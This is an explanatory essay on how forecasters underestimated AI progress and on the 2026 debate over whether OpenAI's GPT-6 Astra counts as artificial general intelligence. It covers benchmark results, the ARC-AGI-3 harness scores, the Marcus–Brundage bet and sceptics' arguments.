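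Researchers surveyed in 2023 were badly wrong about mathematics. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem around 2050, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. AI systems had done both mathematical tasks by 2026. Their mistake resembled that of people who used driving to forecast general intelligence. The respondents ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, when it mattered more that a computer can check a proof.

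The same pattern appears in forecasts of performance on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites a September 2025 paper in which the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. These tested competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, respectively.

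In a newer example, from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The size of the error is less certain than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier systems had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 was therefore two problems ahead of their combined total.

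In its survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked experts what METR's time horizon for software tasks, at 80 per cent success, would be by the end of the year. The best system at the time had reached 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made predictions around the end of 2024 about the end of 2025.

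| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (score of 1 for human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
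| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They came very close on two benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated the other two. They also expected little more than half the revenue that the three companies reached. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the shortfall. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling would have given

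3 × 6.4 = $19.2 billion.

Actual revenue grew nearly fivefold. These forecasters were mostly junior people with unusually high expectations of AI, yet they still underestimated its sales. They also expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did.

Some forecasters expected much more progress than the median. On the very hard programming problems that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, the top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60 per cent by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33 per cent. In the institute's 2025 surveys, experts and superforecasters usually gave similar forecasts, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. The median superforecaster then expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent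 success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

Past underestimates do not justify moving every forecast of AGI closer, because many people who expect AGI late have reasons other than slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, though the group with later dates did slightly better. Epoch AI also contrasts two well-known forecasters. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that it will take several more decades. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much a high score indicates about AI's ability to replace human workers.

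## The claim of September 2026 that general intelligence has arrived

In September 2026 two industry leaders said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. Researchers had been trying to predict its date in surveys since 1972. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither said what a machine has to do to qualify. In others' later tests, Astra did very well at mathematics and at learning unfamiliar games, but it completed only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

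### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman spoke more for himself than for the company. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At the launch briefing, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account reprinted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

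Brockman had been vaguer still in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that this had not happened. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for general intelligence. He was predicting what most people would think, and he did not commit to Astra as the model that would convince them.

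OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. The definition once had legal force, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause that AGI would trigger. The two companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed term, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Brockman's claim therefore had no contractual consequences.

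Huang gave even less support for his claim. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, mentions that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more are to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year and that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

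### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, tried to supply what the two men had left out. On 10 September it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It began by saying that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The table shows some of its findings.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
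| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Use ordinary programs on a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 57.2% |
| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Pass for a person in conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
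| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models |

Most of these tests have no pass mark, so it is hard to say whether Astra passed or failed them. Astra comes closest to a clear success on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, where its scores are near the maximum. Earlier models succeeded in conversation, and Astra probably would too, but that is an inference.

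Astra was not directly evaluated on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. Some of the older tests would be hard to give it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a cup of coffee. Taking that test would require a robot. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which takes years. Nilsson's employment test covers every job that people are paid to do.

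Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, thinks the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. He told Information Age, an Australian computing magazine, that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that a high benchmark score does not by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. She also criticised OpenAI's definition for using economic value as the measure, because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

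### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure learning rather than stored knowledge. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

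ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The model could also run at six levels of reasoning effort.

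| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was preserved, but its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent when it had only notes. The model could evidently work out the games but had difficulty writing down enough to continue. Preserving its reasoning raised the score by at least 35 percentage points at the same effort, although Brockman had told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system's memory takes the form of notes or something else. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

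The scores measure different things. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism from outside researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. That criticism doesn't fit the Provider Adapter result well, since the adapter supplied memory rather than hints about the games.

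Astra's efficiency was more surprising than its score. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game to record, for example, the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to extend or retract them. 虎嗅网 objects that Astra discards this notation afterwards, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next, whereas a person who had played twenty such games would expect to have improved.

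ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus measured Huang's claim against ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI. In shortened form, the tasks are:

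1. Follow a new film and explain its plot, its characters and when to laugh.
2. Answer similar questions about a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize standard with little or no human involvement.
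8. Write screenplays of Oscar standard on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize standard on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027. He would then receive $2,000 for a charity of his choice, and otherwise he gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. To break even on average, he needs a probability of winning, *p*, such that

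*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000,

which gives *p* ≈ 91 per cent. Someone close to the industry was therefore willing to act as if success within three years was very likely.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection has some merit, because almost no human being would have general intelligence by this standard. Three of the ten tasks call for a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery. A system may miss only two of the ten, so it must succeed at one or more of these three.

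Forrester also says that Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the bet. Marcus did help to write one in 2025, with a well-educated adult as its standard. But the ten tasks are older than both that definition and Astra, so he chose the harder of two existing tests rather than inventing a harder one after seeing the model.

### Proofs and paid work

AI systems made discoveries of the highest standard in 2026, at least in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.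 Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have independently verified the proof, and suggests that it may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

These proofs refute the view that machines can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about Astra, because an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Astra's own contribution at its launch was smaller, an improvement to a result about gaps between prime numbers.

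The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21 per cent for Astra and 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. To count as general intelligence under OpenAI's charter, a machine must outperform people at *most* valuable work. The index covers only work that can be delivered through a computer, and even there neither model reaches half. But scores rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, so they may soon pass half.

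Reliability explains part of the difference between proofs and projects. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but only tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. The ratio is

720 / 70 ≈ 10,

about twice the fivefold gap that researchers had measured in 2025 for earlier models. An employer who cannot easily check the work would be more interested in the 70 minutes. The same article describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. New shops often lose money under human managers too, but few human managers would forget the rent.

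### General since 2023, or not yet

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, now at Stanford, think that AGI arrived long before Astra. In 2023 they argued that existing language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very good. Predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of its subject, so a machine that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Human brains work differently, since people who lose their language after brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics.

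The distinction between breadth and skill is useful, and it makes the word "AGI" much less impressive. If a chatbot of 2023 qualifies as AGI, the release of Astra changed only the level of skill. The ordinary idea of strong AI includes both, because a machine that attempts everything badly is not at the human level.

Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. It would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Bach is criticising how current models become capable, which sets no limit on what they can do, since an employer has no reason to care how much a model read before it started work. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also complicate his point, because the model learned new games in fewer actions than most people, though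 only after an enormous amount of training.

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point means that Astra has not surpassed Goertzel, but a system need not surpass him to reach the human level. The missing spark is a more serious objection, but the proofs of 2026 make it harder to say what such a spark would produce that machines cannot.

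*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, answers an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI was already here. It objects that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which companies can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The Remote Labor Index partly supports this objection, since Astra did far worse on it than on FrontierMath. The index also shows that real-world flexibility can be measured and that models are rapidly improving at it.

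Rodney Brooks argues that machines still fall short of people in the physical world. In January 2018 he predicted when a robot would be able to find its way around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that companies were training robots on videos of people's hands, which do not record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has collected data from them on the scale of the text and pictures used to train language models. This is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind software, but it is not an objection to a definition of AGI that covers only desk work.

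### Van Rooij's argument from computational complexity

Some cognitive scientists reject the goal. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij of Radboud University in the Netherlands and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that nobody can build a human-like mind by learning from data in a feasible amount of time.

They make the task as easy as they can. An engineer may use any learning method and has access to perfect examples of what people do in various situations. From these, the method must produce a program *A* of limited size. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of behaviours that would count as human-like, out of a set *B* of all possible behaviours. The program succeeds if

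P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a random guess is right 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method guaranteed to find such a program quickly could also solve *NP-hard* problems quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for these problems, which include finding the best possible timetable, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no learning method can be guaranteed to find such a program quickly, and bigger computers would not help much against the combinatorial explosion.

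Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, identified the weak step in the proof. The theorem concerns a method that works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns with no structure a learner could use. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is among the hard patterns.

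In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three units is NP-hard in the worst case. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections, because the examples they care about are not the worst case. Language models also produce acceptable replies far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues regard such systems as decoys that only look human-like, but that is a dispute about what the systems can do, which has to be settled by testing them rather than by their theorem.

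Some of the reaction to these critics was abusive. Monroe (2026) reports in *The AGI Inquisition* that online attacks on van Rooij, her co-author Olivia Guest and the AI critics Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru increased around the time of Astra's release.

### Responsible scepticism and partial changes of mind

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts the recent results but doubts the speed and scale of the change that others expect. He is responding to people who think AI will automate its own development within a few years, then far surpass human beings, and then transform the world very quickly. He does not dismiss current models as fancy auto-complete or assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never reproduce.

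One of Williams's sceptical arguments is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He does not think this or any other sceptical argument is decisive, and he admits that the people he disagrees with have often forecast better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI system did so in July 2025. The rarity of extraordinary events is a reasonable starting point, but it should count for less as specific evidence, such as Williams's own examples, accumulates.

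Financial markets seem to share his doubt about speed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' argument that explosive growth, if investors really expected it, should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In a standard textbook formula, the real interest rate is

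*r* = ρ + θ*g*,

where ρ measures impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption and θ is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ equal to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent would raise the rate from 3 to 11 per cent. The absence of any such jump shows that investors do not expect that kind of growth soon. It does not show whether they are right, or whether Astra is general.

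Other sceptics conceded particular points in 2026. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines in its games, even once machines could finish them, but it changed its mind because of Astra's replays. Marcus's position also moved a little. After GPT-5 was released in 2025, he had stressed that the model still struggled to follow the rules of chess. In remarks that the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes, he called Astra's success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive", though not proof of AGI. He said the key question was how robust the ability would be, and suspected that Astra would do best where someone can verify the answers. The proofs and the Remote Labor Index results have since fitted that expectation.

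### Who moved the standard

Musser describes how researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as victories at chess and Go. Critics of the sceptics see the same habit in the response to Astra. It is unreasonable to drop a test merely because a machine has passed it, but some changes of standard are reasonable. Deep Blue's success at chess led to nothing general, so anyone who had taken chess as a sign of general intelligence had good reason to change their mind.

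ARC Prize is in a fairly strong position because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not retreating when it repeated this in September. But it also plans a harder test each time models catch up, and a company might fairly ask when this will end. François Chollet, who created the series, answered in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Walsh's example of an eight-year-old is a version of the same standard. His bet with his hat would be more useful if he had named a task, because a sceptic cannot lose such a bet without naming one.

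The charge against the companies rests on their own documents. OpenAI's charter sets a demanding standard, and its president replaced it with a "spiritual concept" on the day he said the AGI era had begun. Shortly before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here. Walsh told Information Age that the term is far from meaningless to a company that needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A financial motive does not make the claim false, but OpenAI could have answered the suspicion by reporting how Astra performed against the charter's standard.

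虎嗅网 goes further and concludes from this disagreement that AGI cannot have arrived, because a real arrival would have ended the argument. That does not follow, since two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about what "AGI" means, as Agüera y Arcas and Bach might.

A better test could make it harder for sceptics to raise the standard afterwards and for companies to train for the tasks. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, proposes that a judge design a work assignment lasting several days, which the machine must carry out through a computer as well as a skilled professional would. The standard would stay fixed and the tasks would stay secret.

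### Possibility, method and date after Astra

Doubt in principle has become the hardest position to connect with evidence. Landgrebe and Smith still hold it, arguing that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to it, but they accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a thinking machine could therefore exist. They deny only that anyone could find its program in a feasible time. Theirs is a doubt about method, which they mean to cover every way of learning from data.

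Marcus and Bach have narrower doubts about method, as did the large majority in AAAI's 2025 survey who did not expect scaling alone to produce AGI. Astra makes this group's predictions harder to judge. Many of them wanted future systems to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In the ARC games, Astra wrote down logical rules and planned with them, as they had hoped. But the network produced the symbols itself and needed no separate rule-based program, so both sides can claim the result.

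Williams and Brooks mainly doubt the predicted timing. Williams thinks the changes will come more slowly and unevenly than the boldest forecasters expect, and Brooks predicts when robots will work in ordinary homes. Their views will be much easier to check than the claim that Astra is AGI, because a working household robot in 2029 would prove Brooks wrong however general intelligence is defined.
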